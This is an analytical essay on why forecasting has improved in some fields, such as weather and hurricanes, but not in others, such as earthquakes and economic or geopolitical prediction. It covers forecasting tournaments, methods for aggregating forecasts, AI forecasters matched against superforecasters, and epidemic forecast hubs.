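Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ measures how sharply the penalty for error curves around its lowest point, and β limits how abruptly the slope of the penalty can change. Each correction to the model must be larger than the new error it causes when the world reacts. For a single probability scored by squared error, raising the forecast by one percentage point must move the true probability by less than one percentage point.

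A forecast that matches the probability resulting from its publication does not always get the best score. In the first example, publishing 40% gives an expected Brier score of 0.240, but publishing 42.5% gives a slightly better 0.239, because the higher forecast makes the recession less likely and the outcome easier to predict.

People also adapt to policies, which can make a model's forecasts wrong even if nobody reads them. Zarnowitz notes that in 1976 the economist Robert Lucas sharply criticized the theory behind the large forecasting models. The Lucas critique is that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their expectations.

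Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation matches expectations, and falls by half a point for each point of unexpected inflation. While people expect 2% inflation, 4% inflation comes with 4% unemployment. A government that sees this pattern in the data might aim for 4% inflation permanently. Once people expect 4%, unemployment returns to 5%, and the pattern in the old data no longer holds. Economists can test a model on old data, as weather researchers do, but a model that fits may depend on expectations people no longer have.

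### Why year-ahead forecasts stalled

Unforeseeable shocks, rather than reflexivity, may explain why economic forecasts miss. British inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than eight points above the Bank of England's forecasts from mid-2021. The Bank re-ran its model with actual energy prices and found that they explained about half of the gap. Other global factors explained most of the rest.

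The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 2026. According to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), the world economy had been doing better than expected before war broke out. The IMF then cut its January forecast of global growth for the year by 0.2 points, to 3.1%.

Shocks explain only part of forecasters' errors. Heilemann and Stekler gave a model of the German economy the actual values of world trade, interest rates, oil prices and government investment for 1980–89. Its errors were still about 60% as large as those of real forecasters for growth, and about the same size for inflation. The model also had the advantage of being fitted to data that included the years it was forecasting.

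Zarnowitz adds that shocks happen at all times but cause large forecasting errors mainly during slowdowns and contractions. An economy with high costs and tight credit may fall into recession after a shock it would have survived a few years earlier. If he is right, forecasters need better measures of how vulnerable the economy is, as well as advance notice of shocks.

Data revisions matter less. Between 1968 and 1999, the first and final figures for German growth differed by an average of 0.4 points, while forecast errors averaged 1.1 to 1.5 points over 1967–2010. Some of the Bank's forecasts of British growth look better against the first published figures than against later ones. But the Bank made its most notorious errors in forecasting inflation, and official British inflation figures do not change after publication.

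Delays in data hamper forecasters more than later revisions do. Most of the German forecasts for the following year, published between October and December, had to start from official figures that ended in June. Nowcasting's success suggests that better observation of the present helps, as it did in weather forecasting, although in economics the benefit has so far faded within a year.

Changes in the structure of the economy are harder to rule out. After 2022 the Bank repeatedly forecast too little inflation and wage growth, and it suspects that workers and firms may now set wages and prices differently. *Forecast accuracy and efficiency at the Bank of England* finds that the Bank's forecasts since 2011 underestimated how much real wage growth raises inflation and assumed too weak a link between inflation and spare capacity. These errors could mean that the economy changed or that the model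 was wrong from the start, and it is hard to tell which from a decade or so of data with only one large inflation surge.

Recessions are rare, so forecasters learn slowly how to predict them. Germany had five in the 44 years that Heilemann and Stekler studied, and two of the four forecasters missed all five. The 153 cases in the international study contain far fewer independent events, since more than a quarter occurred in 2009. But rarity cannot explain why forecasts of ordinary growth and inflation stopped improving, because economists get new outcomes for those every quarter.

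Forecasters also have reasons to keep their forecasts close to one another's, which is known as herding. Zarnowitz points out that warning of a downturn too early and ahead of others can harm a forecaster. If a lone false alarm harms a forecaster three times as much as a lone correct warning helps, warning alone is worthwhile only when the chance of recession is above 75%.

OECD forecasts cluster around those of other organisations, and the errors of private and IMF forecasts have a correlation above 0.9. However, forecasters who never looked at each other's work would also produce similar forecasts if they used the same data and methods.

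Two findings suggest that incentives are not the main problem. First, forecasters miss booms as well as recessions, and their growth forecasts are still about 1.5 percentage points too low in December of a boom year. Reluctance to deliver bad news would not cause that, though herding might. Second, and more tellingly, none of the statistical models the Bank tested would have clearly beaten its inflation forecasts over the decade, even though models are not subject to reputational incentives.

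The simplest form of reflexivity, in which warnings prevent recessions, fits the record badly. If it were right, there would be many warnings followed by continued growth. But forecasters missed recessions mostly because they rarely predicted any. In April of the year before the one being forecast, they predicted a recession in only 13 of 1,306 cases, and 5 of those 13 recessions happened.

Forecasts can still affect the economy more slowly. Beaudry and Willems (2018), in *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism*, found that recessions and fiscal problems are more likely in countries whose past growth the IMF had overestimated. To test whether optimism was a cause, they used the fact that some IMF officials assigned to countries are habitually more optimistic than others. The damage appears over several years, so this effect does not explain why forecasters miss a recession that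 is months away.

Another form of reflexivity would leave almost no trace. Governments and central banks try to prevent the recessions they see coming, and forecasters who expect them to succeed will not predict one. If 20 recessions threaten, forecasters spot 10 of them, and policymakers prevent 8 of those 10, then 12 recessions will occur. Forecasters will have foreseen only 2 of the 12, or 17%, even though they spotted half of the threats.

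Nobody can count the recessions that policymakers prevented, so we can't tell from the published record how large this effect is. Emerging economies offer a rough check, because their governments often have less room to borrow or cut interest rates in a downturn and so should prevent fewer of the foreseeable recessions. If prevention explained most of the misses, forecasts made before recessions should be more accurate in those economies. Forecasts made in the April before a recession were too high by 7.35 points in emerging economies and 4.68 in advanced ones. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because recessions in emerging economies are also deeper and the data are often poorer. A better test would compare forecasts that assumed unchanged policy with outcomes in the cases where policy did not change.

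## Geopolitical forecasting: gains from selection, training, averaging and machines

Wars, elections and treaties are hard to forecast for the same reasons as the economy, since people react to one another and the most important events are rare. For a long time, nobody could say how accurate such forecasts were, because analysts preferred phrases such as "might happen", which can mean anything from 10% to 90%, as Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments*. Once researchers asked for probabilities and scored them, within a few years they found ways to improve accuracy substantially.

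### Tetlock's study of expert judgement

The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported the first large test of geopolitical forecasting in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over almost 20 years, he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. According to Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, experts rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. The outcomes might be economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%.

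Tetlock compared the experts with chance, which he likened to a chimpanzee throwing darts, and with a rule that always predicts more of the same. Dan Gardner and Tetlock report in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011) that the average expert did slightly better than chance and slightly worse than the rule, and that formal statistical models beat everyone.

The experts fell into two groups, and the popular summary that they are no better than dart-throwing chimpanzees describes only the average of the two. "Hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything and often called outcomes certain or impossible, did worse than chance. "Foxes", who drew on many sources and were less certain, beat chance and sometimes the extrapolation rule, though not by much. Neither political ideology nor access to classified information explained the difference.

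The questions also favoured random guessing. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, cites the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that the study was hard on experts, who might have done better against chance if some questions had been easy. Berkeley undergraduates, who stood in for people without expertise, did terribly. Tetlock also had to promise the experts anonymity, so they had little incentive to do their best. But these points apply only to the comparison with chance, and don't explain why a rule that requires no knowledge of politics did slightly better than the average expert.

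### The US intelligence tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five research teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions, mostly about events between a month and a year ahead. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, IARPA chose questions with a reasonable probability estimate between 10% and 90%. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. The Atlantic's *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) reports that each team could recruit, train and experiment as it liked, and that forecasts were due at 9 a.m. every day.

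The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the competition. Its best algorithms put the probability on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. That figure has no baseline, so comparisons of Brier scores are more informative. On Brier score, the project beat the simple average of its own control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%.

The project randomly assigned its volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone, in teams or in prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as a forecast. Random assignment means that differences between these groups are probably effects of the methods and not of the people. Tetlock and colleagues give these estimates:

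| Method | Comparison | Approximate gain |
|---|---|---|
| Training against cognitive biases | No training (randomised) | 10% |
| Teams or prediction markets | Working alone (randomised) | 10% |
| Better aggregation algorithm | Unweighted average of forecasts | 35% |
| Recruiting and keeping better forecasters | Other research teams (not randomised) | 10% of the project's lead |

If the first three gains are reductions in error that multiply, they leave 53% of the original error (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.65). That is a 47% reduction, so most of the 60% advantage over the control group came from methods any organisation could copy. Selecting the best forecasters presumably accounts for much of the rest.

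Each year the project took the top 2% of its forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them in elite teams. Their scores didn't slip back towards the average the following year, which suggests they hadn't merely been lucky. In the second year, the average forecast of five teams of 12 superforecasters beat IARPA's target for the fourth year. Tetlock reports in *Who is good?* that the elite teams also beat two prediction markets by 20–35%.

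This doesn't show how much of the superforecasters' success came from talent. They received the title, better teammates and more stimulation together, and Tetlock and colleagues say they still need to test how ordinary forecasters would have done with the same title.

### Why averaging works

The largest single gain came from combining forecasts. Even a plain average has an advantage that follows from arithmetic:

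crowd squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the forecasts

Each person's error is the error of the average forecast plus the difference between that person's forecast and the average. When these sums are squared and averaged across people, the cross terms cancel because the differences add up to zero. The average individual squared error is therefore the squared error of the average forecast plus the variance of the individual forecasts.

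Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 50%, 70% and 90%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117. Their average forecast, 70%, has a squared error of 0.09. The difference, 0.027, equals the variance of the three forecasts, (0.04 + 0 + 0.04) / 3. If the event doesn't happen, the individual errors average 0.517 and the average forecast's error is 0.49, so averaging again reduces the error by 0.027.

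The crowd can never do worse than its average member, but it can do worse than its best member, who scored 0.01 when the event happened. Averaging also gains nothing if everyone gives the same number. It helps economists little because their forecasts cluster together and miss in the same direction.

Adding people can also make a crowd less accurate. If a fourth person says 10% and the event happens, the variance rises to 0.0875, but the average individual error rises more, to 0.29. The crowd's error therefore increases from 0.09 to 0.20. A good crowd needs members who disagree but are reasonably accurate.

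### Extremizing

The Good Judgment Project's algorithm also pushed the average away from 50%, which is known as extremizing. A common formula is

new probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where p is the average forecast and a is the amount of stretching. With a = 1 nothing changes, and with a = 2 a forecast of 70% becomes 84%.

Extremizing makes sense because each person may know something the others don't. Suppose three people start at 50% and each then finds an independent piece of evidence that justifies 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone who had all three pieces would multiply the odds and get 343 to 27, or 93%. The plain average is still 70%, the same as if all three people had found the same piece of evidence. Extremizing with a = 3 gives the correct 93%.

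If all three had instead read the same newspaper article, 70% would already be correct and extremizing would make the forecast overconfident. Publishing 93% when the evidence supports 70%, or the reverse, worsens the expected Brier score by about 0.05. Extremizing therefore helps when forecasters have different information and are individually cautious, but does harm when they share their information or are already overconfident. Forecasters have to use resolved questions to learn how much to extremize.

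### One-time gain or continuing progress?

The tournament compared methods with one another over a few years, so its results don't form a trend like the one in weather forecasting. An organisation makes a large one-time gain when it replaces guesswork with scoring and starts selecting, training and pooling forecasters. After that, it can only refine these steps.

There are some signs of later progress. Superforecasters' accuracy improved from one year to the next on the standard measures. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, the blogger Scott Alexander puts professional forecasters at about 35 on a scale where 100 is perfect, and Samotsvety, a more recent elite team, at 40 to 50. But the upper figure comes from the team's own track record, which Alexander describes as "something of an advertisement".

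Other evidence points to a plateau. Alexander asked an AI model to repeat a 2010 study of sports betting with data from today's much larger prediction markets, and the model found almost no improvement since then. Alexander couldn't follow its reasoning and doesn't vouch for the result.

For human forecasters, then, the gain seems to be mostly one-time, although slow progress would be hard to detect because organisers write new questions every year. Improvement is also difficult because a wrong forecast of an election or war, unlike a bad weather forecast, rarely reveals an error that would recur in the next one.

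### Accuracy at longer horizons

Tetlock told Edge (2015) that superforecasters were about as accurate 400 days ahead as regular forecasters were 80 days ahead. Accuracy here means how well forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't, regardless of calibration. The fivefold difference in range is impressive, but the tournament had almost no questions about events more than 400 days away.

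In Tetlock's earlier studies, hardly anyone did appreciably better than chance on questions about events five years ahead, and those who did were no better than simple extrapolation. Researchers have little other evidence on long-range forecasting because the questions take so long to resolve. Testing a method on five-year questions, revising it and testing it again would take a decade.

Machine forecasters haven't filled this gap. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked two of them whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement shows that the machines can reproduce a superforecaster's judgement, but nobody can tell until 2040 whether that judgement was good.

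### Machine forecasters

A machine forecaster is usually a large language model inside a program that searches for news, breaks the question into parts and combines several forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting website Metaculus, estimates that a good program improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. It also reports that recalibrating the machines' forecasts on past results, a method similar to extremizing, improved their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

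The Forecasting Research Institute compares such systems with superforecasters on ForecastBench. Half of its questions come automatically from data series, such as share prices and records of armed conflict, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 in October 2025, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters.

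By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi AI also ranked above superforecasters on market questions, which depend more on judgement about one-off events.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated from them since. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although the original tournament had shown that teams do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the institute acknowledges that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn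 2026.

The comparison is unfair to the machines in another way. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 update pointed out that the update compared a single model with the median forecast of a crowd, which benefits from averaging.

A more serious problem is that forecasters on ForecastBench can see the current market price. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. *The copier line* found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price and that none demonstrably beat it. A program that copied the price would therefore have beaten most of them, so the market questions are a poor test of who can forecast independently.

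Metaculus runs a cleaner test. A team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems answer the same new questions, and the AI systems can't see the professionals' forecasts. In the Metaculus analysis of spring 2026, there were 99 shared questions, and the organisers picked the AI team using its results on other questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores for all six seasons:

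| Season | Professionals' lead (points per question) |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | 20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

On yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two teams' probabilities for the actual outcome. A lead of 20 points means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the machines did. A lead of 0.26 points means about 0.3% more, which is too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935).

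The change in questions each season probably doesn't explain the drop. The 95% confidence interval for the professionals' lead was 11.4 to 28.6 points in the second quarter of 2025, as Metaculus reported at the time, and −2.4 to 4.9 in spring 2026. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system in spring, but only four did in summer.

The summer results also show the limits of averaging. The ten best AI systems almost matched the professionals, while a team of all 274 trailed them by 12.08 points. Metaculus takes the median of yes-or-no forecasts, so the identity for averages doesn't apply exactly, but the harm from weak members evidently outweighed the benefit of their diversity.

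In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August, while the contest was still running. In July, Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of an AI winning the contest at 15%, and superforecasters have underestimated other AI advances too.

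The Cup is weaker evidence than the team comparison. It has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot, and the more AI systems enter, the more likely one is to get lucky. De Neufville, who now works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches but thinks language models have come close to the best humans. A year earlier, de Neufville had argued that they couldn't compete.

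Machines still seem weaker at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they did significantly worse on these questions in a test about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the machines had since improved but were still behind top superforecasters. This matters because governments choosing a policy need to know what would happen under each option.

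### Leakage in tests on past questions

Developers would like to test machine forecasters on thousands of questions that have already resolved, much as weather researchers re-run their models on past dates. But a language model's training data may include the outcome, or its search tool may return an article written afterwards, so the model can reproduce the answer instead of forecasting it. Telling the model to ignore that information doesn't solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study in which models given this instruction had Brier scores that differed by 52% from those of models that didn't have the information.

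Even a little leakage can change which forecaster scores better when the scores are close. In one test on past questions, AIA Forecaster scored 0.108, against 0.111 for superforecasters (lower is better). Its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results. If leaks revealed the outcomes of 3% of the questions and cut the system's error on those from 0.11 to zero, its average score would fall by 0.0033, slightly more than its lead of 0.003.

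Another study used 177 past questions and reported a Brier score of 0.0934 for its model and 0.0952 for the human crowd. The researchers had recalibrated the model's forecasts but not the crowd's, and without that step the model scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. An informal check on different questions also failed to reproduce the result.

The safest remedy is a prospective test, as in earthquake research, so the Metaculus comparison deserves more weight than earlier claims of parity. But prospective tests are slow, and a developer has to wait months to learn whether a change helped.

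### How much predictability is left

Machine forecasting will soon level off if human forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone can know. Daniel Reeves makes this case from a 2010 study by Goel, Reeves and colleagues. In that study, prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for American football games and 6% for film revenues, measured by root-mean-square error. The football model used only home advantage and each team's win-loss record.

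Alexander replies that these percentages make real progress look small. Adding the teams' records to a model based only on home advantage improved it by 0.8 percentage points. The market improved on that by another 0.4, half the gain from knowing which teams were playing. Leagues also use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched, so sport may be unusually hard to predict.

The 2010 study had already addressed this last objection by repeating the comparison using only games between a winning and a losing team. The best market's error was 13.0, against 13.5 for the simple model, still a gain of only about 4%.

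Alexander's other argument is that Metaculus professionals, who mostly answer geopolitical questions, score 0.13 Brier points better than someone who always says 50%, compared with 0.04 for sports markets. This suggests that geopolitics is more predictable than sport, but always saying 50% is a very weak baseline. Knowing that the United States is unlikely to bomb Canada would earn part of the 0.13, so the comparison doesn't show how much skilled judgement adds to a good simple model.

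To estimate the room for improvement, Alexander supposes that machines might outperform the best humans by as much as earlier advances improved on what came before. For events that a market puts at 50% and that later happen, such a machine would give an average probability of 54%. A more optimistic analogy, to the gap between chess programs and grandmasters, gives 62%.

These gains are larger than they look. If the machine is calibrated and its forecasts average 50%, its average forecast for events that happen is 50% plus twice the separation, the part of the Brier score that measures how well it sorts likely events from unlikely ones. An average of 54% for events that happen therefore implies a separation of 0.02 and a Brier score of 0.23, which is 8% better than the market's 0.25. An average of 62% implies a score of 0.19, or 24% better. However, the analogies behind the estimates are loose,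 and Alexander gives only about a 70% chance that machines will go far beyond top humans.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict instead that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. The near-tie on Metaculus fits both views, because AI could be about to level off or about to pull ahead. A clear and lasting AI lead over a team of professional forecasters on new questions would be evidence against Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction.

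If machines failed to pull ahead, the result would be harder to interpret, because nobody can re-run history to see how often an election or a war would have turned out differently. Weather researchers do something close to this with their models. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying the strategy game Freeciv as a substitute. Researchers can replay the game many times from the same saved position, compare a machine's forecasts with the range of outcomes, and measure how much the machine missed, at least within the game.

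## Which explanations survive the comparison

Weather and hurricane forecasts have been getting more accurate for decades, while forecasts of large earthquakes and of next year's economy have barely improved. Geopolitical forecasts improved a lot within a few years, once researchers began to score them. The table compares these five fields on the six candidate explanations and splits verification into how often outcomes arrive and how long they take.

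| Field | Outcomes per year | Delay before resolution | Stability of the process | Observability of its state | Gains from ensembles | Reflexivity | Sustained investment | Measured improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global weather | At least 365, worldwide | Hours to two weeks | High | Good | Large at long range | None | Decades | About one day of range per decade |
| Hurricanes | About 150 (two-day Atlantic forecasts) | 12 hours to 5 days | High | Good for track, long poor for intensity | Moderate | None | Decades, with an intensity project since 2009 | Track error down two-thirds since the 1970s; intensity error flat until the 2010s |
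| Earthquakes (California) | About 54 of magnitude 3.95 or more; one of magnitude 7 or more per decade | A day to ten years | High | Poor | Small | None | Decades of monitoring, formal tests since 2006 | Better next-day forecasts; little change for large earthquakes |
| Economy | 4 growth figures per country; a recession about every nine years in Germany | Months to two years | Changes with policy and expectations | Partial and late | Small | Present, size unknown | Decades | Better for the current year; no clear gain a year ahead |
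| Geopolitics | Roughly 100 or more tournament questions | Mostly a month to a year | Low | Partial | Large | Present, size unknown | A four-year tournament, then smaller projects | Large gain within a few years, then little until machine forecasters |

### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

Checking forecasts often is not enough to improve them. Hurricane forecasters checked their intensity forecasts for three decades with little progress, and economists' growth forecasts have also improved little, even though new figures come out every quarter. It is harder to tell whether checking is necessary, because nobody can show that forecasts improved without scoring them. The best evidence that it is necessary comes from geopolitics, where analysts made vague forecasts for decades and researchers found better methods soon after they began asking for probabilities.

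Stable dynamics are not sufficient for forecasts to improve either, as earthquakes show, since faults obey the same physics every year. They are also not necessary for a single large gain, since geopolitical forecasting made one without them. But they may be necessary for steady progress, because researchers can test a new weather model on decades of old weather and trust the result, while an economist who tests a model on old data may be fitting expectations that people no longer hold.

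Observability has the strongest support, because the evidence comes from comparisons within a field, where most other things stay equal. Weather forecasts were less accurate for the southern hemisphere than for the northern until satellites and better data assimilation closed the gap. In economics, the clearest gains have come from measuring the current quarter better. But good measurements are not enough on their own. Aircraft data sometimes made simulated hurricanes weaken abruptly until developers changed how the model used the data.

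Ensembles help but are neither necessary nor sufficient for steady progress. The gain of one day per decade was in single weather forecasts rather than ensembles, and geopolitical forecasting seems to have levelled off after its large gain from pooling forecasts.

Economists have had decades of funding, so investment alone is not enough to make forecasts improve. It is probably necessary where progress depends on satellites and supercomputers, but its effect is easy to overstate, since governments may also keep funding a field because its forecasts improve.

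A lack of reflexivity (forecasts affecting the outcomes they predict) is not enough to make a domain improve, as earthquakes show, and geopolitical forecasters made their large gain despite reflexivity. Its absence could still matter for steady progress. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) retells the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but did not wash between patients and so infected them. This made every forecast come true, so the physician could not use the results to improve.

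### Verification needs a model that forecasters can correct

These results fit a combined explanation better than any single one. Frequent verification speeds progress only where forecasters can observe the relevant state and correct the model. A rough way to express this is

lasting corrections = errors recorded × share traced to a cause × share of those that can be fixed

A field that records 300 errors a year, traces 10% of them to a cause and can fix a fifth of those makes six lasting corrections a year. If it can't trace any, checking its forecasts twice as often won't produce any corrections. Hurricane forecasters were in roughly that position with intensity before their models could represent a storm's core. Seismologists are still in that position with large earthquakes, and forecasters who miss a war rarely find an error that will recur.

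Training a machine-learned weather model corrects errors without anyone needing to understand their cause. But this works only when the training data describe both the starting state and the outcome well. Neural networks trained on earthquake catalogues, which don't record the stress on faults, have had far less success.

### How little five fields can prove

Suppose each of the six conditions is either present or absent, and a field succeeds if its forecasts improve for decades. Weather and hurricane forecasting succeed and have all six conditions. Forecasting of large earthquakes lacks frequent outcomes, observability and ensemble gains. Economic forecasting lacks stability, observability, ensemble gains and freedom from reflexivity. Geopolitical forecasting lacks stability, observability, sustained investment and freedom from reflexivity.

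The six conditions can form 63 combinations of one or more. For 52 of these, both successful fields met every condition in the combination and each of the other three fields lacked at least one, so 52 different rules fit the record equally well. The five fields do eliminate some popular rules, including "verification alone" and "verification plus investment".

Even this overstates the evidence. Hurricane forecasts depend on global weather models, so hurricane and weather forecasting are barely independent successes, and anyone who picks these fields already knows how they turned out. Hindsight can also distort the ratings, because it is easy to call a field badly observed once its forecasts have failed. The comparisons within fields therefore deserve more weight than the table.

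### One-time gains and gains that accumulate

Pooling, selecting and debiasing forecasters raise accuracy once. The limit on pooling follows from a formula. If n forecasters have the same error variance σ², and each pair's errors have correlation ρ, then

error variance of the average = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten forecasts cuts the error variance by 45%, averaging a hundred cuts it by 49.5%, and no number of forecasts can cut it by more than half. The errors of private and IMF growth forecasts have a correlation above 0.9, so averaging any number of forecasts with errors that correlated would cut the variance by less than 10%.

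Debiasing has a limit too, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster has no miscalibration left to remove. Removing inconsistency can also improve accuracy only until none is left. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose 861 patients from personality tests. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, and on new cases the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. The formulas contained no new knowledge and were more accurate because they applied the clinicians' rules consistently.

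Better observations and models produce gains that accumulate, because each improvement builds on the last, but these gains are often slower than those from copying proven methods. The methods that any organisation could copy from the US intelligence tournament removed about 47% of the original error. Two-day hurricane intensity errors fell by 2% a year between the 2000s and the 2010s, and at that rate the same reduction would take about 31 years. A new field such as AI forecasting can therefore expect quick gains at first, but they are little evidence of whether progress will continue.

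Machine forecasters of geopolitics don't yet fit into either group. They have improved for two years, though what people can observe about politics hasn't obviously improved. So far they have caught up with teams of professionals, which could be a one-time gain. If they become much more accurate than those teams, that would show that better models alone can produce accumulating gains, and it would weaken the case that improvement depends on observability.

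### Three earlier theories

*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) argues that whether experts deserve trust depends partly on the task. On this account, researchers found skill in physicists and error in clinical psychologists because their tasks differed. Experts do better, the paper argues, when what they judge is static and predictable, when the task repeats and gives feedback, and when they can break the problem into parts.

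*The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (Stewart, Roebber and Bosart, 1997) supports the emphasis on tasks. It found that the accuracy of human temperature and precipitation forecasts differed much more between the two tasks than between forecasters. Shanteau's stress on feedback and on problems that experts can break into parts also fits the five fields, since tracing an error means finding the part that caused it. Shanteau expected experts to do better when the thing they judge is static, but the atmosphere changes constantly. He also expected them to do better with things than with human behaviour, which fits weather and economics but not earthquakes.

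Kahneman and Klein argue that skilled intuition has two requirements. The environment must contain valid cues, which are things people can identify that have a stable relationship to what happens next. People also need enough practice, with rapid and unequivocal feedback, to learn those cues. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* (2015) describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under such conditions.

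Economic forecasts fit this theory well, because those for the current year have improved while those for next year, where cues are weak and feedback is slow, have not. Geopolitics is a harder test. Kahneman and Klein call long-term political forecasting a "zero-validity environment", partly because Tetlock's experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. They also point to how different the 20th century might have been if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. This example is a good reason to doubt forecasts decades ahead, and it is consistent with the later success of forecasts up to a year ahead.

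Experts' failure at a forecasting task is weak evidence that the task is impossible. In the 1990s, official forecasts of hurricane intensity barely beat a simple statistical rule, but they now beat it by a wide margin. A domain's validity can change because new instruments and models can supply cues that nobody had before. The theory describes what a person can learn from existing cues, while the largest gains in weather forecasting came from creating new ones.

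Their conditions for replacing people with a formula fit the five fields better. Users need to know which variables matter, measure the outcome reliably, have many similar cases and expect circumstances not to change soon. The benefit must also justify the cost. These conditions closely match observability, verification, stability and investment.

Nate Silver, a statistician known for election forecasts, compared 13 fields in his 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*, according to Electronic Design's *Weather forecasting bests economic, seismic predictions*. A passage quoted in the blog post *Nate Silver's new book* (2012) says weather forecasters succeeded because they accepted long ago that their knowledge was imperfect. They learned that data and computers alone were not enough. Another post, *The weatherman is not a moron* (2012), describes Silver's "prediction paradox", the idea that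 people plan more successfully when they are humbler about their ability to predict.

Evidence from geopolitics partly supports Silver's view, because Tetlock's cautious "foxes" forecast better than the confident "hedgehogs". But humility mainly improves calibration, which is only part of accuracy. Seismologists admit that they can't predict large earthquakes and test their models strictly, yet their forecasts have hardly improved. Silver's remark about data and computers is also less convincing now that machine-learned weather models beat physics-based ones on many measures.

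### A check on epidemic forecasting

Epidemics were not among the five fields, so they can be used to check the combined explanation. Outcomes are reported weekly from dozens of places, but reported cases are a late and partial count of infections, and people change their behaviour. If the explanation is right, pooling should help, forecasts should be better where the current state of the epidemic is easier to observe, and weekly scoring alone should not produce steady progress. This check is weaker than a prospective test because the results were already public.

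According to the workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, US research groups in the early 2010s mostly published influenza forecasts months or years after the season, using different targets and scores. In 2013, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) launched a shared challenge, now called FluSight, in which teams submit forecasts every week during the season, before the outcomes occur. In April 2020, the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched a similar hub for COVID-19.

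Both hubs combine the submissions into an ensemble, in recent years usually by taking the median. The baseline repeats the latest weekly figure and bases its uncertainty on past changes. Teams state ranges that should contain the outcome with a given probability, and each range receives this score, where lower is better:

interval score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside

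Here α is the share of outcomes that should fall outside the range, so a 95% range has an α of 0.05. If a team gives a 95% range of 400 to 600 admissions and 650 occur, the score is 200 + 40 × 50 = 2,200. The hubs take a weighted average of these scores over several ranges to get the weighted interval score.

#### The ensemble's advantage

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* found that the ensemble's error over 79 weeks was 39% below the baseline's, while the best single model's was 37% below. The ensemble produced the best forecast less often than any other model, yet it ranked in the top half more than 75% of the time. Its lead over the best single model was small, but nobody knew in advance which model that would be, and nine others did no better than the baseline.

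Ensembles do not always rank first. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) ranked the influenza ensemble second in 2021–22 and fifth in 2022–23. Its performance was still the most consistent across states, and in 2022–23 it matched or beat the baseline in all 52 jurisdictions.

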